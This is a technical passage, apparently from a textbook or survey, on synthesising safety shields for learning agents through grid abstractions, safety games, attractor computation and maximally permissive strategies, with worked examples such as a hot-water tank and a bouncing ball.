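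Reissig, Weber and Rungger call a relation with these properties a feedback refinement relation (*Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, 2015). An exact or over-approximated grid has these properties by construction, and the relation pairs each state with its cell, as in *Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers* (2017).

Safety follows by induction. Let $W$ be a set of safe cells, and let the strategy give every cell in $W$ at least one action whose transitions all stay in $W$. Suppose the real system starts in a state $s_0$ with $H(s_0) \in W$. If $H(s_t) \in W$ at some step, the strategy gives such an action $a$, and by condition 1 the agent can take it. By condition 2, whatever state $s_{t+1}$ follows, the model has a transition from $H(s_t)$ to $H(s_{t+1})$ under $a$, so $H(s_{t+1}) \in W$. The system therefore never leaves the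 cells in $W$, and every point in those cells is safe. If the rule needs memory, the same argument works with pairs of a cell and a state of the safety automaton.

The reverse does not hold. A real system may have a safe strategy although its grid has none.

Reissig and colleagues also allow a state to belong to several overlapping cells. This helps with imprecise sensors, which may report either of two neighbouring cells when the state is near their border. Condition 2 then requires a transition to every cell that contains $s'$.

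### Why ordinary simulation is not enough

Simulation is an older and weaker way to relate a system to its model. It requires only that the model can match every step of the real system, regardless of who chooses the step. Suppose a car on ice slides into a ditch whether the driver brakes or coasts, while in the model it stops if the driver brakes and slides if the driver coasts. The model simulates the car because coasting in the model matches the only real step, from ice to ditch, even though braking is safe in the model and unsafe in reality.

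Requiring the model to match each step with the same action solves this case. It does not rule out a model with a handbrake that the real car lacks, because an extra action only adds behaviour to the model. If every action is always available, as with the ball, same-action simulation through $H$ is equivalent to the two conditions above.

Alur, Henzinger and colleagues (1998), in *Alternating Refinement Relations*, solve the general problem by separating the choices of the agent from those of the environment. Their relation, alternating simulation, is itself a game. Applied to a shield, each round has four moves:

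1. An attacker chooses an action for the agent in the model.
2. A defender responds with an action for the agent in the real system.
3. The attacker chooses one of the outcomes that this action can have in the real system.
4. The defender chooses an outcome of the model's action with the same label.

If the defender can keep going forever, then the agent can enforce in reality whatever it can enforce in the model. On the icy road, the attacker chooses to brake in the model. The real car slides into the ditch whatever pedal the defender picks, but braking in the model can only stop the car, so the defender cannot match the slide and loses. For finite systems, Alur and colleagues show how to check the relation in polynomial time.

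Reissig and colleagues point out two practical problems with alternating simulation. The first is that the defender may choose the real action by looking at the exact state, which a shield that observes only cells cannot do. In one of their examples, two real states share an abstract state. Action 1 leads out of one and action 0 out of the other, while the wrong action leaves the system where it is. Alternating simulation holds because a suitable action always exists, but a controller that cannot distinguish the two states has no way to pick the right action. The second problem is that the real controller may have to simulate the abstraction as it runs to keep track of the abstract state, and an abstraction can have millions of states and billions of transitions.

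Feedback refinement avoids the first problem by requiring the same action in the model and in reality. It avoids the second by requiring a transition to every abstract state that matches the real outcome, whereas alternating simulation requires a transition to only one of them. The controller can then act on any current cell reading without running the abstraction alongside the real system. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) describes feedback refinement as a special case of alternating simulation. Reissig and colleagues prove that the stricter conditions are necessary if every controller for the abstraction is to work on the real system using only cell readings and produce only behaviour that the abstraction predicts.

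### What coarse cells do to the shield

A sound model can include behaviour that the real system never shows, and the shield has to guard against that behaviour too. On the coarse grid for the ball, the cell with velocities from −3 to −2 has transitions to cells with the same velocity range. Each transition is possible from some point in the cell, but the model can take them repeatedly, as if the ball returned to the slow end of the cell after every step. In the model, a ball dropped from 9 metres can therefore fall to the ground at less than 3 m/s, whereas a real one lands at about 13 m/s. After landing that slowly, the ball rebounds less than half a metre, which is too low for the player to hit, and it is soon dead.

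With cells this large, the modelled ball can lose energy in mid-air, and the winning region shrinks or disappears. Brorholt and colleagues (2025) used velocity and height intervals of 0.02 for their shield, which gave 1.43 million cells, half of them for a ball that has already stopped. They report that coarser grids make the shield less permissive or leave no safe action.

*Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) gives an even simpler example. A point circles the origin of a plane at constant distance, turning clockwise by 1.2 radians (69 degrees) per step, and must avoid a round obstacle in the centre. There are no actions to choose between, and a point that starts outside the obstacle stays safe forever because its distance from the origin never changes. We can cover the square from −2 to 2 in each direction with a grid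 of cells of width 1, and assume that the obstacle lies within the four central cells.

- These four cells are unsafe from the start.
- The eight cells that share a side with them fall next. For example, the point $(1, 0)$ moves to $(0.36, -0.93)$, which lies in a central cell but outside a small obstacle.
- The corner cells follow. The point $(1, 1)$ moves to $(1.29, -0.57)$, in a cell that is already lost.

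All 16 cells are now losing, though most of the square is perfectly safe.

### How the number of cells grows

Smaller cells reduce spurious behaviour, but a grid with $n$ intervals in each of $d$ dimensions has $n^d$ cells. With 100 intervals, that is 10,000 cells for two variables, 100 million for four and a trillion for six. Halving the cell width multiplies the number of cells by $2^d$. In a cruise-control model, in which a car must follow another without crashing, Brorholt and colleagues (2023) found that a grid of 190,000 cells gave no safe strategy from the initial state. Halving the cell width produced a working shield but required 1.5 million cells, about eight times as many, as expected with three variables.

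Some variables can be left out of the grid. In the cart-pole problem, a cart has to balance a pole by moving left and right. The state consists of the pole's angle and angular velocity and the cart's position and velocity. If the safety rule concerns only the angle, the cart's position and velocity can be omitted because they do not appear in the equations for the pole. A grid with 30 intervals per variable then needs 900 cells instead of 810,000. But leaving out a variable that affects safety can make the shield unsound. UPPAAL COSHY fixes every omitted variable at its initial value, which is harmless for a clock that is always zero when the agent acts, but not for the speed of an oncoming car.

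### Refining only where the game fails

Most cells in a fine grid cover regions where the extra detail makes no difference. *Counterexample-Guided Control* (Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar, 2003) proposed starting with a coarse abstraction and using lost games to decide where to refine it. If the agent loses the abstract game, the environment has a winning strategy in that game, and the algorithm checks whether the real environment could carry it out. If it could, no refinement will help. Otherwise the strategy is spurious, and the algorithm splits the abstract states that made it possible and solves the game again. The counterexample has to be a strategy rather than a single trace because the environment's moves depend on what the agent does.

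In the example of the ball that drifts to the ground, the model lets the velocity stay between −3 and −2 only because that interval contains starting points with $v \geq -2.019$. Splitting the interval at −2.019 removes this loop. From the upper piece the ball always moves to the lower piece, and from the lower piece it always leaves the original interval, so it spends at most two steps there, as a real ball does. The split adds only one interval, whereas a uniformly finer grid would divide every other interval as well.

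For systems with infinitely many states, this process may never end, because each round can remove one spurious strategy and leave another. A simpler remedy is to stack several grids of different resolutions and use the coarse cells wherever they suffice.

### Changing the coordinates

Both remedies keep the cells rectangular in the original variables, which suits few systems. The 16-cell grid fails for the circling point because the point's circular path cuts across the square cells. Brorholt and colleagues (2024) describe the point by its angle and its distance from the centre. The distance never changes, so the point stays in the same row of cells. The obstacle fills the bottom rows, and no cell above leads into them, so solving the game removes no other cells.

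In general, they choose a function $g$ from the old coordinates to the new ones and lay the grid over the new ones. To find the successors of a cell $C$, they map it back, apply the real dynamics $\delta$ and map the result forward again:

$$\delta_{\text{new}}(C, a) = g\big(\delta(g^{-1}(C), a)\big).$$

Here $g^{-1}(C)$ contains every original state that $g$ maps into $C$, even if several of them share the same new coordinates. The method is therefore sound for any $g$, and a poor choice of $g$ only adds spurious behaviour.

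For the ball, they replaced the height with the mechanical energy, which is $9.81p + \frac{1}{2}v^2$ for a ball of 1 kg. Energy stays constant during free flight, so it can no longer decrease between bounces in the model. The height can still be computed from the energy and velocity. Pairing energy with height instead leaves open whether the ball is rising or falling, and every cell was losing with that pair.

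| Problem | New coordinates | Cells before | Cells after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite that must avoid several obstacles | angle, distance from the centre | 176,400 | 27,300 |
| Bouncing ball | energy, velocity | 520,000 | 650 |
| Cart-pole | angle, angular velocity relative to a fitted curve | 900 | 400 |

The satellite's shield took 10 seconds to compute instead of 2 minutes and 41 seconds, and it no longer marked a wide ring around the central obstacle as unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues chose the grid sizes by eye so that the shields before and after looked similar, so the speed-ups are approximate. For the ball they report 1.3 seconds instead of 19 minutes. That comparison probably overstates the speed-up, because the 19-minute run in the 2023 paper used 3.6 million cells. A grid of 900,000 cells took a little over two minutes in that paper, so the speed-up on grids of comparable fineness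 is more likely about a hundredfold than nearly a thousandfold.

The cart-pole has no obvious quantity that stays constant or nearly constant, as the satellite and the ball do. Brorholt and colleagues first solved its game for three steps on a grid of 400 cells, since solving it to the end made every cell losing. This showed roughly where the safe actions change, and they fitted a cubic curve through the middle of that region. They then measured angular velocity relative to the curve, and with these new coordinates 400 cells were enough for a full shield. But the gain is small compared with those for the satellite and the ball, and it is not clear how well curve fitting would work with more than two variables.

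### Between two decisions

The proof above covers only the moments at which the agent acts. A ball that takes off at 0.9 m/s lands 0.18 seconds later and is below the 1-centimetre mark for only 0.02 seconds of that time, so a check every 0.1 seconds can easily miss that period. An object that circles at a distance of 2 from the centre, at one radian per second, travels 2.4 units between decisions 1.2 seconds apart, so it could pass through a small obstacle on its path without violating the rule at any decision point.

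One solution is to make violations permanent in the model. In the 2025 model of the ball, a very weak bounce moves the ball into a "Stop" state. If this happens between two decisions, the ball is still in that state at the next decision, and the game is lost.

Enlarging each obstacle by a safety margin can account for the system's motion between decisions. If the system moves at most $u$ units per second and acts every $P$ seconds, it is always within $P/2$ seconds of a decision, and so within $uP/2$ units of a position checked on the grid. A margin of $uP/2$ is therefore enough. For the circling object, this margin is 1.2 units with $P = 1.2$ and 0.05 units with $P = 0.05$. Set-based reachability programs can be more precise because they compute all positions during the step, not only those at its end.

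More frequent decisions make the margin smaller, but they also increase spurious behaviour. If the player of the ball game acted every 0.05 seconds, the velocity would change by only 0.49 per step, and half the points in a cell of width 1 would stay within the same velocity interval instead of 2%. A shorter period therefore usually needs a finer grid. If the period can vary, for instance because the controller sometimes responds late, the abstraction has to include a transition for every possible delay. Brorholt and colleagues tried this with delays between 0.05 and 0.1 seconds, and the shield for the ball changed only slightly.

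## The safety game and its winning region

Both the safety automaton and the abstraction are needed to tell whether an action is safe. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that most runtime monitors check only the trace and intervene once it would start to violate the specification, which may be too late for a learning agent. Shield synthesis therefore runs the automaton and the abstraction side by side and treats the combination as a game.

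### The product game

Let the safety automaton have states $Q$, initial state $q_0$, moves $\delta$ and safe states $F$, and let the abstraction have $Q_M$, $q_{0,M}$, $\delta_M$ and $F_M$. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues, a game state is a pair $(q, q_M)$, so the set of game states is $G = Q \times Q_M$. Play starts at $g_0 = (q_0, q_{0,M})$. In each round the environment picks a label $l$, and then the agent, which sees the label, picks an action $a$. Both automata read the pair $(l, a)$ and move:

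$$\delta_G\big((q, q_M), l, a\big) = \big(\delta(q, (l,a)),\; \delta_M(q_M, (l,a))\big).$$

The agent wins a play if the play never leaves the safe set

$$F_G = (F \times Q_M) \,\cup\, \big(Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M)\big).$$

A strategy for the agent maps each game state and label to an action. It wins from a state $g$ if every play that starts in $g$ and follows the strategy stays in $F_G$, whatever labels the environment picks. The winning region $W$ is the set of states from which the agent has a winning strategy.

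### Why a contradicted abstraction counts as won

The first part of $F_G$ contains the states in which the rule has not been broken. The second part contains the states in which the environment has violated the abstraction. These states count as safe even if the rule has been broken.

Without the second part, almost every game would be lost. The environment may pick any label, including a water level 90 litres higher than the last one, so it could make any tank overflow in a single move. With the second part, the environment can still pick that label but loses the play if it does, which has the same effect as forbidding every move that the abstraction excludes. A later section covers what the shield does when a real environment contradicts the model.

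Alshiekh and colleagues merge all states where the abstraction is contradicted into a single "paradise state", which the play never leaves. They also merge the states where the rule is broken but the abstraction is intact into a single error state. If the rule breaks first, the play has already left $F_G$, and the agent loses even if the abstraction is later contradicted.

The abstraction must therefore reject a trace as soon as it contains an impossible label. If it rejected the trace only two steps later, the environment could use those two steps to break the rule, and the shield would have to guard against a trace that cannot occur. Alshiekh and colleagues avoid this by assuming that $F_M$ contains no state from which every continuation eventually leaves $F_M$. Deleting such states is the same kind of pruning used to construct the safety automaton.

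Under this convention, a hazard missing from the model, like the trains at the railway crossing, even helps the agent win the game. For example, if the water level in a model of a 100-litre tank never rose above 99 litres, the agent could win by flooding the tank.

### Who moves first

Many papers use the opposite order of moves. In the game of Könighofer and colleagues (2025), the agent first picks an action and the environment then picks one of its possible outcomes. In their example, a drone flies over a grid in a southwest wind. If it heads north from cell 3A, the environment can let it arrive in 3B or push it into 4B. Cell 4A is a losing position because the wind can push the drone into a building in 5B whether it heads north or east.

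The two move orders differ only in where a round begins. A game in which the environment moves first becomes one in which the agent moves first if the new positions are pairs $(g, l)$, where $l$ is the label the environment has just picked. The agent's action $a$ leads to $g' = \delta_G(g, l, a)$, the environment responds with a label $l'$, and the new position is $(g', l')$. The agent wins from $g$ in the old game if and only if, for every $l$, it wins from $(g, l)$ in the new one.

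For the other direction, let each state be a pair $(v, a)$ of the last position and the action chosen there. The environment picks a label that names the next position $v'$, the agent picks an action $a'$, and the new state is $(v', a')$. A pair $(v, a)$ with $v$ safe is winning exactly if $a$ is a safe action in $v$. The previous section used the same construction to turn a grid of cells into an automaton.

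The two moves within a round must not be swapped, because the agent would then choose its action after seeing the outcome. This can easily happen in the water tank example of Alshiekh and colleagues. Their general definition pairs each action with the label the agent saw before acting, but the tank's abstraction pairs each action with the level it produces. If the environment had to pick that level first, it might choose a rise of one litre, and the agent could then close the valve. Water never rises in this tank with the valve closed, so the play would contradict the abstraction and the agent would win. The agent could win this way from every safe level without planning ahead. In this example, therefore, either the agent must move first or the labels must shift by one step.

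### One step of control, repeated

To find the winning region, begin with a single round. *Partial Solvers for Generalized Parity Games* calls the states from which a player can force the play into a set $X$ in one step the controllable predecessors of $X$. For the agent in the product game, they are

$$\mathrm{CPre}(X) = \{\, g \in G : \text{for every } l \text{ there is an } a \text{ with } \delta_G(g, l, a) \in X \,\}.$$

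If the agent moves first, the two quantifiers change places: there must be an action whose outcomes all lie in $X$.

Now let $X_0 = F_G$ and repeat

$$X_{i+1} = F_G \cap \mathrm{CPre}(X_i).$$

The set $X_i$ contains the states from which the agent can stay safe for at least $i$ more rounds. The car at speed 4 with 5 cells left before the cliff can survive two more steps but not three, so it belongs to $X_2$ but not to $X_3$. Each set contains the next one, because staying safe for longer is harder. Since $G$ is finite, the sets stop shrinking after at most $|G|$ rounds, and the last one satisfies

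$$X = F_G \cap \mathrm{CPre}(X).$$

A set with this property is a fixpoint. From each of its states, the agent can make sure that the next state is also in the set, so it can stay there forever. The empty set is also a fixpoint, but a useless one. The winning region is the greatest fixpoint, which contains all the others. The iteration finds this region because it starts with every safe state and removes only states that are certainly lost.

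The same computation looks different from the environment's side. A state is outside $\mathrm{CPre}(X)$ if the environment has a label to which every action of the agent leads out of $X$. The complements $Y_i = G \setminus X_i$ therefore start with the unsafe states, $Y_0 = G \setminus F_G$, and grow by

$$Y_{i+1} = Y_i \cup \{\, g : \text{for some } l,\ \delta_G(g, l, a) \in Y_i \text{ for every } a \,\}.$$

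Their limit is the environment's attractor of the unsafe states, which is the set of states from which the environment can force the play into an unsafe state. This attractor is the losing region, and $W$ contains all other states. Giannetti (2024), in *Games on Graphs*, describes this as the duality of safety and reachability games. The agent wins the safety game for $F_G$ from exactly the states where the environment loses the reachability game for the complement of $F_G$.

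### An algorithm that looks at each edge once

Calculating $\mathrm{CPre}$ from scratch in every round is slow. In a one-way corridor of 10,000 cells that ends in a pit, each round removes only the last remaining cell, so a program that checks all the cells in each round performs about 100 million checks. In general, this method takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of edges.

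A faster method works backwards from the unsafe states and keeps a counter for each of the agent's decisions. The game can be drawn as a graph in which each vertex belongs to the player who moves there. In the product game, each state $g$ is an environment vertex with one edge for each label $l$. That edge leads to an agent vertex $(g, l)$, which has one edge for each action. The counter of an agent vertex is the number of its edges that lead to vertices not yet known to be lost.

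```
lost  := all unsafe vertices
queue := all unsafe vertices
for each agent vertex v:
    count[v] := number of edges out of v

while queue is not empty:
    remove the first vertex w from queue
    for each edge from a vertex v to w, with v not in lost:
        if v is an environment vertex:
            add v to lost and to queue
        else:
            count[v] := count[v] - 1
            if count[v] = 0:
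                add v to lost and to queue

return all vertices that are not in lost
```

An environment vertex is lost if it has even one bad edge, because the environment will take that edge. An agent vertex is lost only when it has no good edges left. The pseudocode assumes that every vertex has at least one outgoing edge, as in the product game. In games where this assumption doesn't hold, agent vertices without outgoing edges must be marked as lost at the start.

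The algorithm terminates because no vertex enters the queue twice. It checks the edges into a vertex only when it removes that vertex from the queue, so it checks each edge at most once. Its running time is therefore linear in the size of the graph, $O(|V| + |E|)$ for vertices $V$ and edges $E$. In the corridor it needs about 10,000 steps.

To follow edges backwards, the program also has to store a reversed copy of the graph, and Giannetti recommends keeping both versions. *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008) points out that a vertex's counter needs a value only once one of its successors is lost. The work after the graph is built then depends only on the number of edges that lead into the losing region, so a large game with few losing states can be solved quickly. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) describes a variant that removes the lost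 vertices in layers. The layers match the sets $Y_i$, so they also show how many moves the environment needs to force a violation.

This is still linear in the size of the graph, which can be enormous. A later section covers symbolic algorithms, which represent sets of states without listing each state.

### Why one player wins from every state

We still have to prove that the algorithm's answer is correct. The proof has one half for each player and gives both a strategy.

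**From every lost vertex, the environment can force a violation.** Number the vertices in the order in which the algorithm adds them to `lost`, with the unsafe ones first. If a lost vertex is not itself unsafe, there are two cases:

- It belongs to the environment. The algorithm added it because it has an edge to a vertex with a lower number, and the environment takes this edge.
- It belongs to the agent. The algorithm added it when its counter reached zero, so all its edges lead to vertices with lower numbers, and the agent cannot avoid them.

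The number falls with every move. It cannot fall forever, so the play reaches an unsafe vertex.

**The agent can stay safe forever from every vertex outside `lost`.** An environment vertex outside `lost` has no edge into `lost`, because the algorithm would have added the vertex when following that edge backwards. An agent vertex outside `lost` has a counter above zero, so it has an edge to a vertex outside `lost`, and the agent takes that edge. The play therefore never enters `lost`, which contains all the unsafe vertices.

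Every vertex is either in `lost` or outside it, so from each vertex one of the two players can force a win. Games with this property are called determined. Rock-paper-scissors is not determined, because the players choose at the same time and neither has a strategy that always wins.

The proof also shows that the states outside `lost` form the greatest fixpoint. Let $Y$ be any set of safe states in which the agent can keep the play forever. The environment cannot force a violation from any state in $Y$, so by the first half of the proof, no state in $Y$ is in `lost`.

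Both strategies depend only on the current vertex, which is why Giannetti calls them memoryless. A shield may still need memory, for example of how many steps the robot has spent on a bomb, but the product already includes this memory in the game state.

### The water tank, worked by hand

The hot-water tank in Alshiekh and colleagues' example holds 100 litres and must never run dry or overflow. Each time the agent opens or closes the valve, it must keep the new setting for at least three seconds. One step lasts one second.

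We measure the level in whole litres. Levels 1 to 99 are safe, while 0 and 100 break the rule. In each step, the agent sets the valve to open or closed, and the environment then picks how the level changes. The level rises by 0, 1 or 2 litres if the valve is open, and stays the same or falls by 1 litre if it is closed.

The safety automaton has six safe states, which record the valve's recent history:

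| State | Valve so far | Next setting |
|---|---|---|
| $q_a$ | closed for at least 3 steps | free choice |
| $q_b$ | open for 1 step | must stay open |
| $q_c$ | open for 2 steps | must stay open |
| $q_d$ | open for at least 3 steps | free choice |
| $q_e$ | closed for 1 step | must stay closed |
| $q_f$ | closed for 2 steps | must stay closed |

The attractor starts with the error state. In the first round, we look for states where the environment can break the rule at the next step, whatever the agent does.

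- In $q_b$ and $q_c$ the valve has to stay open, and the level may rise by 2. Levels 98 and 99 are lost in both states, because they can reach 100 or more.
- In $q_e$ and $q_f$ the valve has to stay closed, and the level may fall by 1. Level 1 is lost in both.
- In $q_a$ and $q_d$ the agent can choose, and no safe level is lost. A tank at 99 can be closed, and a tank at 1 can be open.

In the second round, we look for states from which the environment can reach one of those six.

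- In $q_b$, level 96 can rise to 98 as the automaton moves to $q_c$, and 98 is lost there. Level 97 can rise to 99, which is lost too.
- In $q_e$, level 2 can fall to 1 as the automaton moves to $q_f$, where 1 is lost.

The third round adds no lost states. An agent that opens the valve in $q_a$ at level 94 may reach $q_b$ at level 96, which is lost, but it can leave the valve closed instead. The counter for the decision at level 96 in $q_b$ starts at 2, drops to 1 because closing the valve would break the three-second rule, and drops to 0 when level 98 in $q_c$ is marked as lost. The decision at level 94 in $q_a$ loses only the option of opening, so its counter stays at 1.

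Nine combinations of a safe level and a valve history are therefore lost. We can now read off which settings are safe, meaning that they keep the play in the winning region whatever the environment does:

| State | Lost levels | Open is safe at | Closed is safe at |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_a$ | none | 1 to 93 | 2 to 99 |
| $q_b$ | 96 to 99 | 1 to 95 | never |
| $q_c$ | 98, 99 | 1 to 97 | never |
| $q_d$ | none | 1 to 97 | 4 to 99 |
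| $q_e$ | 1, 2 | never | 3 to 99 |
| $q_f$ | 1 | never | 2 to 99 |

The agent must not open a closed valve at level 94 or above. It may still do so at 93, because in the worst case the level rises to 95, 97 and 99, and the agent can then close the valve in time. Similarly, it must not close an open valve at level 3 or below. It may still do so at 4, because in the worst case the level falls to 3, 2 and 1, and the agent can then open the valve again.

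These limits agree with those of Alshiekh and colleagues, whose shield prevents the valve from opening above level 93 and keeps it open in a low tank until the level reaches 4. The exact upper limit in the paper is somewhat unclear, because the formula requires a level below 100 but the labels treat any level above 99 as a violation. The two limits are equivalent in whole litres. With fractions of a litre, the stricter limit of 99 gives the threshold of 93, since three open steps add at most 6 litres and $93 + 6 = 99$.

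Their game for the tank has 602 states. The abstraction divides the tank into 100 levels, from 0 to 99, and pairing these with the six states of the rule gives 600 states. The other two are the error state and the paradise state. They report that most of the states are winning and show one path through those that are not. It starts at level 3 in $q_d$, where closing the valve can lead to level 2 in $q_e$, then to level 1 in $q_f$, and then to failure. The level might instead stay the same for a step, which would avoid the failure, but the shield has to forbid closing the valve because the abstraction allows the worst case. The shield took less than a second to compute.

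### When the initial state is lost

If the initial state $g_0$ lies in $W$, the agent has a safe action at the start, and after every safe action it has another. If $g_0$ lies outside $W$, the rule is unrealizable for the abstraction, meaning that no shield can guarantee it in every environment that the abstraction allows. This follows from determinacy, since the environment has a winning strategy wherever the agent has none. A shield built anyway would have an empty list of safe actions for at least one first label.

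For a smaller tank with a capacity of 8 litres, a shield exists because the agent can open the valve at level 1, and three steps later the level is at most 7. With a capacity of 7 litres, the agent loses from every state. The environment wins by raising the level by 2 whenever the valve is open and lowering it by 1 whenever it is closed. The agent eventually has to open a closed valve to keep the tank from running dry. The tank then contains at least 1 litre, and three steps with the valve open add 6, so it overflows.

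This result means only that the model does not rule out an overflow in a 7-litre tank. The users of a real tank that size may draw enough hot water to keep it from overflowing for years.

The environment's strategy shows the engineers what they could change. There are three possibilities:

1. **The rule.** If the valve has to keep each setting for only two seconds, opening it at level 1 adds at most 4 litres, and the 7-litre tank has a shield.
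2. **The abstraction.** If measurements show that the inflow never exceeds 1 litre per second, three open steps add at most 3 litres, and the original rule becomes realizable. The same happens when a finer grid removes spurious behaviour.
3. **The starting point.** In the 100-litre tank, an agent that takes over at level 98 one second after someone has opened the valve is already lost. If it takes over at the same level with the valve closed for three seconds or more, it can stay safe forever.

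Könighofer and colleagues (2025) recommend lowering the safety requirements where possible. Bloem and colleagues automated a related step for hardware designs, where the shield may deviate from the design for at most $k$ steps. If the game has no winning strategy, their procedure increases $k$ and solves the game again.

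## Maximally permissive strategies and minimal interference

The winning strategy in the previous section picks one action in each position. A learning agent needs more freedom to explore, so a shield uses a strategy that returns a set of actions from which the agent chooses.

### Strategies that return sets

A history $h = l_0 a_0 l_1 a_1 \ldots l_t$ lists the moves so far and ends with a label to which the agent has not yet responded. A set-valued strategy $\sigma$ maps each history to a set of actions $\sigma(h) \subseteq A$. A history or play is consistent with $\sigma$ if each of its actions was in the set that $\sigma$ returned at that point. The strategy is winning if

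1. $\sigma(h)$ is non-empty for every consistent history $h$, and
2. every consistent play stays in the safe set $F_G$.

Without the first condition, a strategy could avoid every violation by returning the empty set and bringing the play to a halt.

One strategy subsumes another if it allows every history that the other allows. A winning strategy is maximally permissive if it subsumes every winning strategy. Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) proposed this comparison in *Permissive strategies*, and preferred permissive strategies for two practical reasons. If a fault temporarily prevents a controller from making one choice, a permissive controller can make another instead of waiting. Engineers can also refine a controller later only if it already allows the behaviour they want.

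In the 100-litre tank, one winning strategy opens the valve when the level falls to 20 and closes it when the level reaches 80. Another does the same at 40 and 60. Neither subsumes the other, because when the level falls to 40, the first keeps the valve closed and the second opens it. The maximally permissive strategy subsumes both. Once the valve has kept its setting for three seconds, this strategy lets the agent choose either setting at every level from 4 to 93.

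### The largest winning strategy

Let $W$ be the winning region, and let

$$\sigma_W(g, l) = \{\, a \in A : \delta_G(g, l, a) \in W \,\}.$$

The strategy $\sigma_W$ allows exactly the actions that keep the play in $W$. If the initial state $g_0$ is in $W$, then $\sigma_W$ is winning and subsumes every other winning strategy. The proof follows that of Bernet and colleagues and has two parts.

The strategy $\sigma_W$ is winning. Since $W$ is a fixpoint, the agent has an action that keeps the play in $W$ for every state in $W$ and every label. The set $\sigma_W(g, l)$ is therefore never empty along a consistent play, and the play never leaves the safe states.

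**It subsumes every winning strategy.** Suppose a winning strategy $\sigma$ allows an action that leads to a state $g'$ outside $W$. From $g'$ the environment can force a violation whatever actions the agent takes, including those $\sigma$ allows. The resulting play is consistent with $\sigma$ but leaves $F_G$, which contradicts the assumption that $\sigma$ is winning. The argument also holds if $\sigma$ uses memory, because the environment's strategy works against every sequence of actions.

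A maximally permissive strategy is unique except after histories it does not allow, because any two such strategies subsume each other and so allow the same histories. This holds only if histories include actions as well as states. Cano and colleagues compare only sequences of states. If braking and coasting always lead to the same states, a strategy that needlessly forbids coasting is still maximally permissive by their definition.

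By the same theorem, a strategy is winning if and only if, after every history it allows, it returns a non-empty subset of $\sigma_W(g, l)$. The agent can therefore choose from these sets in any way, even at random, and change its policy at any time without risking safety.

### What the strategy has to remember

The sets depend only on the current game state and label, so $\sigma_W$ needs no memory beyond the game state. But the shield must be able to determine that state. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) study shields whose inputs arrive up to $\delta$ steps late. Such a shield must evaluate an action before observing the effects of the previous $\delta$ actions, so it must store those actions and consider every state they could have led to. For a simulated car approaching a crosswalk, with half-second steps, synthesis took 0.8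 seconds without delay and 119 seconds with a three-step delay.

### The same idea in supervisory control

Control engineers had a theorem of this kind before the work on permissive strategies. Ramadge and Wonham's supervisor is also a set-valued strategy. After each sequence of events, it returns the events that may happen next, always including the uncontrollable ones. Let $K$ be a set of event sequences that contains every prefix of its members. $K$ is controllable if, for every sequence $s$ in $K$ and every uncontrollable event $u$ that can follow $s$, the sequence $su$ is also in $K$. A supervisor can restrict a system to exactly $K$ only if $K$ is controllable.

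The union of controllable sets is controllable, because any $s$ in the union belongs to one of the sets, and that set also contains $su$. The union of all controllable sets of legal sequences is therefore the largest such set, called the supremal controllable sublanguage. It corresponds to the set of histories that $\sigma_W$ allows.

*Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) connects the two theories by translating the supervised system into a graph on which the controller and the environment take turns. At each state the controller can enable at most one controllable event, and the environment then chooses between the enabled event and the uncontrollable ones. The same attractor computation as for a safety game finds the states that the controller must avoid. Here too, the maximally permissive solution depends only on the current state.

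The theories differ in what they require besides safety. Ehlers and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine with two recipes. One recipe has one grinding step and two brewing steps, and the other has two grinding steps and three brewing steps. The user's button is uncontrollable, while grinding, brewing and pouring are controllable. After the first grinding step, the maximally permissive supervisor allows both grinding and brewing, so it leaves the choice of recipe open. If safety were the only requirement, disabling every controllable event would satisfy it whenever any supervisor does, but the machine would never make coffee.

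Supervisory control also requires non-blockingness, which means the supervisor must ensure that the system can always reach a state engineers have marked as completing a task. A shield only has to ensure that the agent always has at least one allowed action. Suppose a delivery robot can enter a walled courtyard that it cannot leave, but where it can stay safely forever. A shield lets the robot enter, whereas a non-blocking supervisor keeps it out if the marked state is the depot outside.

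Non-blockingness requires only that completion remain possible, not that it ever happen, so a maximally permissive supervisor still exists. But if the agent must eventually reach a goal, there is usually no maximally permissive strategy, as a later section explains.

### Why every blocked action must be blocked

Since $\sigma_W$ subsumes every winning strategy, a shield that uses it blocks an action only if allowing it would make the guarantee impossible. This property is called minimal interference. The proof so far assumes an adversary who picks the worst label at every step, but a learning agent usually faces a random process. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore prove a version for Markov decision processes (MDPs). It has four premises:

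1. The abstraction allows the real process, and it rejects impossible traces as early as possible.
2. The process, the agent and the shield have produced a finite run $s_0, a_0, \ldots, s_k$. The shield is now in state $g = (q, q_M)$ and sees the label $l = f(s_k)$.
3. The shield blocks an action $a$, which means that $\delta_G(g, l, a) \notin W$.
4. Whether a label is possible does not depend on the action that the agent takes after seeing it. The proof uses this premise without stating it.

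The theorem states that some MDP $\mathcal{M}'$ fits the abstraction and can produce the labels seen so far under the same actions, but that once the agent takes $a$ in $\mathcal{M}'$, it has a non-zero probability of breaking the rule, whatever it does later.

The proof constructs $\mathcal{M}'$ from the abstraction. Its states are pairs $(p, l)$ of an abstraction state and a label, and the shield observes only the label. When the agent takes an action $b$, the abstraction moves to $p' = \delta_M(p, (l, b))$, and $\mathcal{M}'$ picks the next label $l'$ uniformly at random from the labels that the abstraction allows in $p'$. Premise 4 ensures that at least one such label always exists. Without this premise, the agent could take an action that contradicts the abstraction, and $\mathcal{M}'$ would have no next state.

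Every finite sequence of labels that the abstraction allows for some actions now has positive probability when the agent takes those actions. This includes the labels seen so far and the labels that an adversary would use to force a violation after $a$.

The attractor computation gives a lower bound on the probability of a violation. If the adversary needs at most $m$ labels to force a violation, this probability is at least $|L|^{-m}$ for every policy, including those that use memory or randomness, where $|L|$ is the number of labels. The bound holds because the process picks the adversary's label with a probability of at least $1/|L|$ each time.

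In the 100-litre tank, for example, the shield blocks closing an open valve at level 3. With the valve closed, the level in $\mathcal{M}'$ either drops by one litre or stays the same, each with probability $1/2$, so the tank runs dry within three steps with probability $1/8$. No policy can do better, because opening the valve early would also break the rule.

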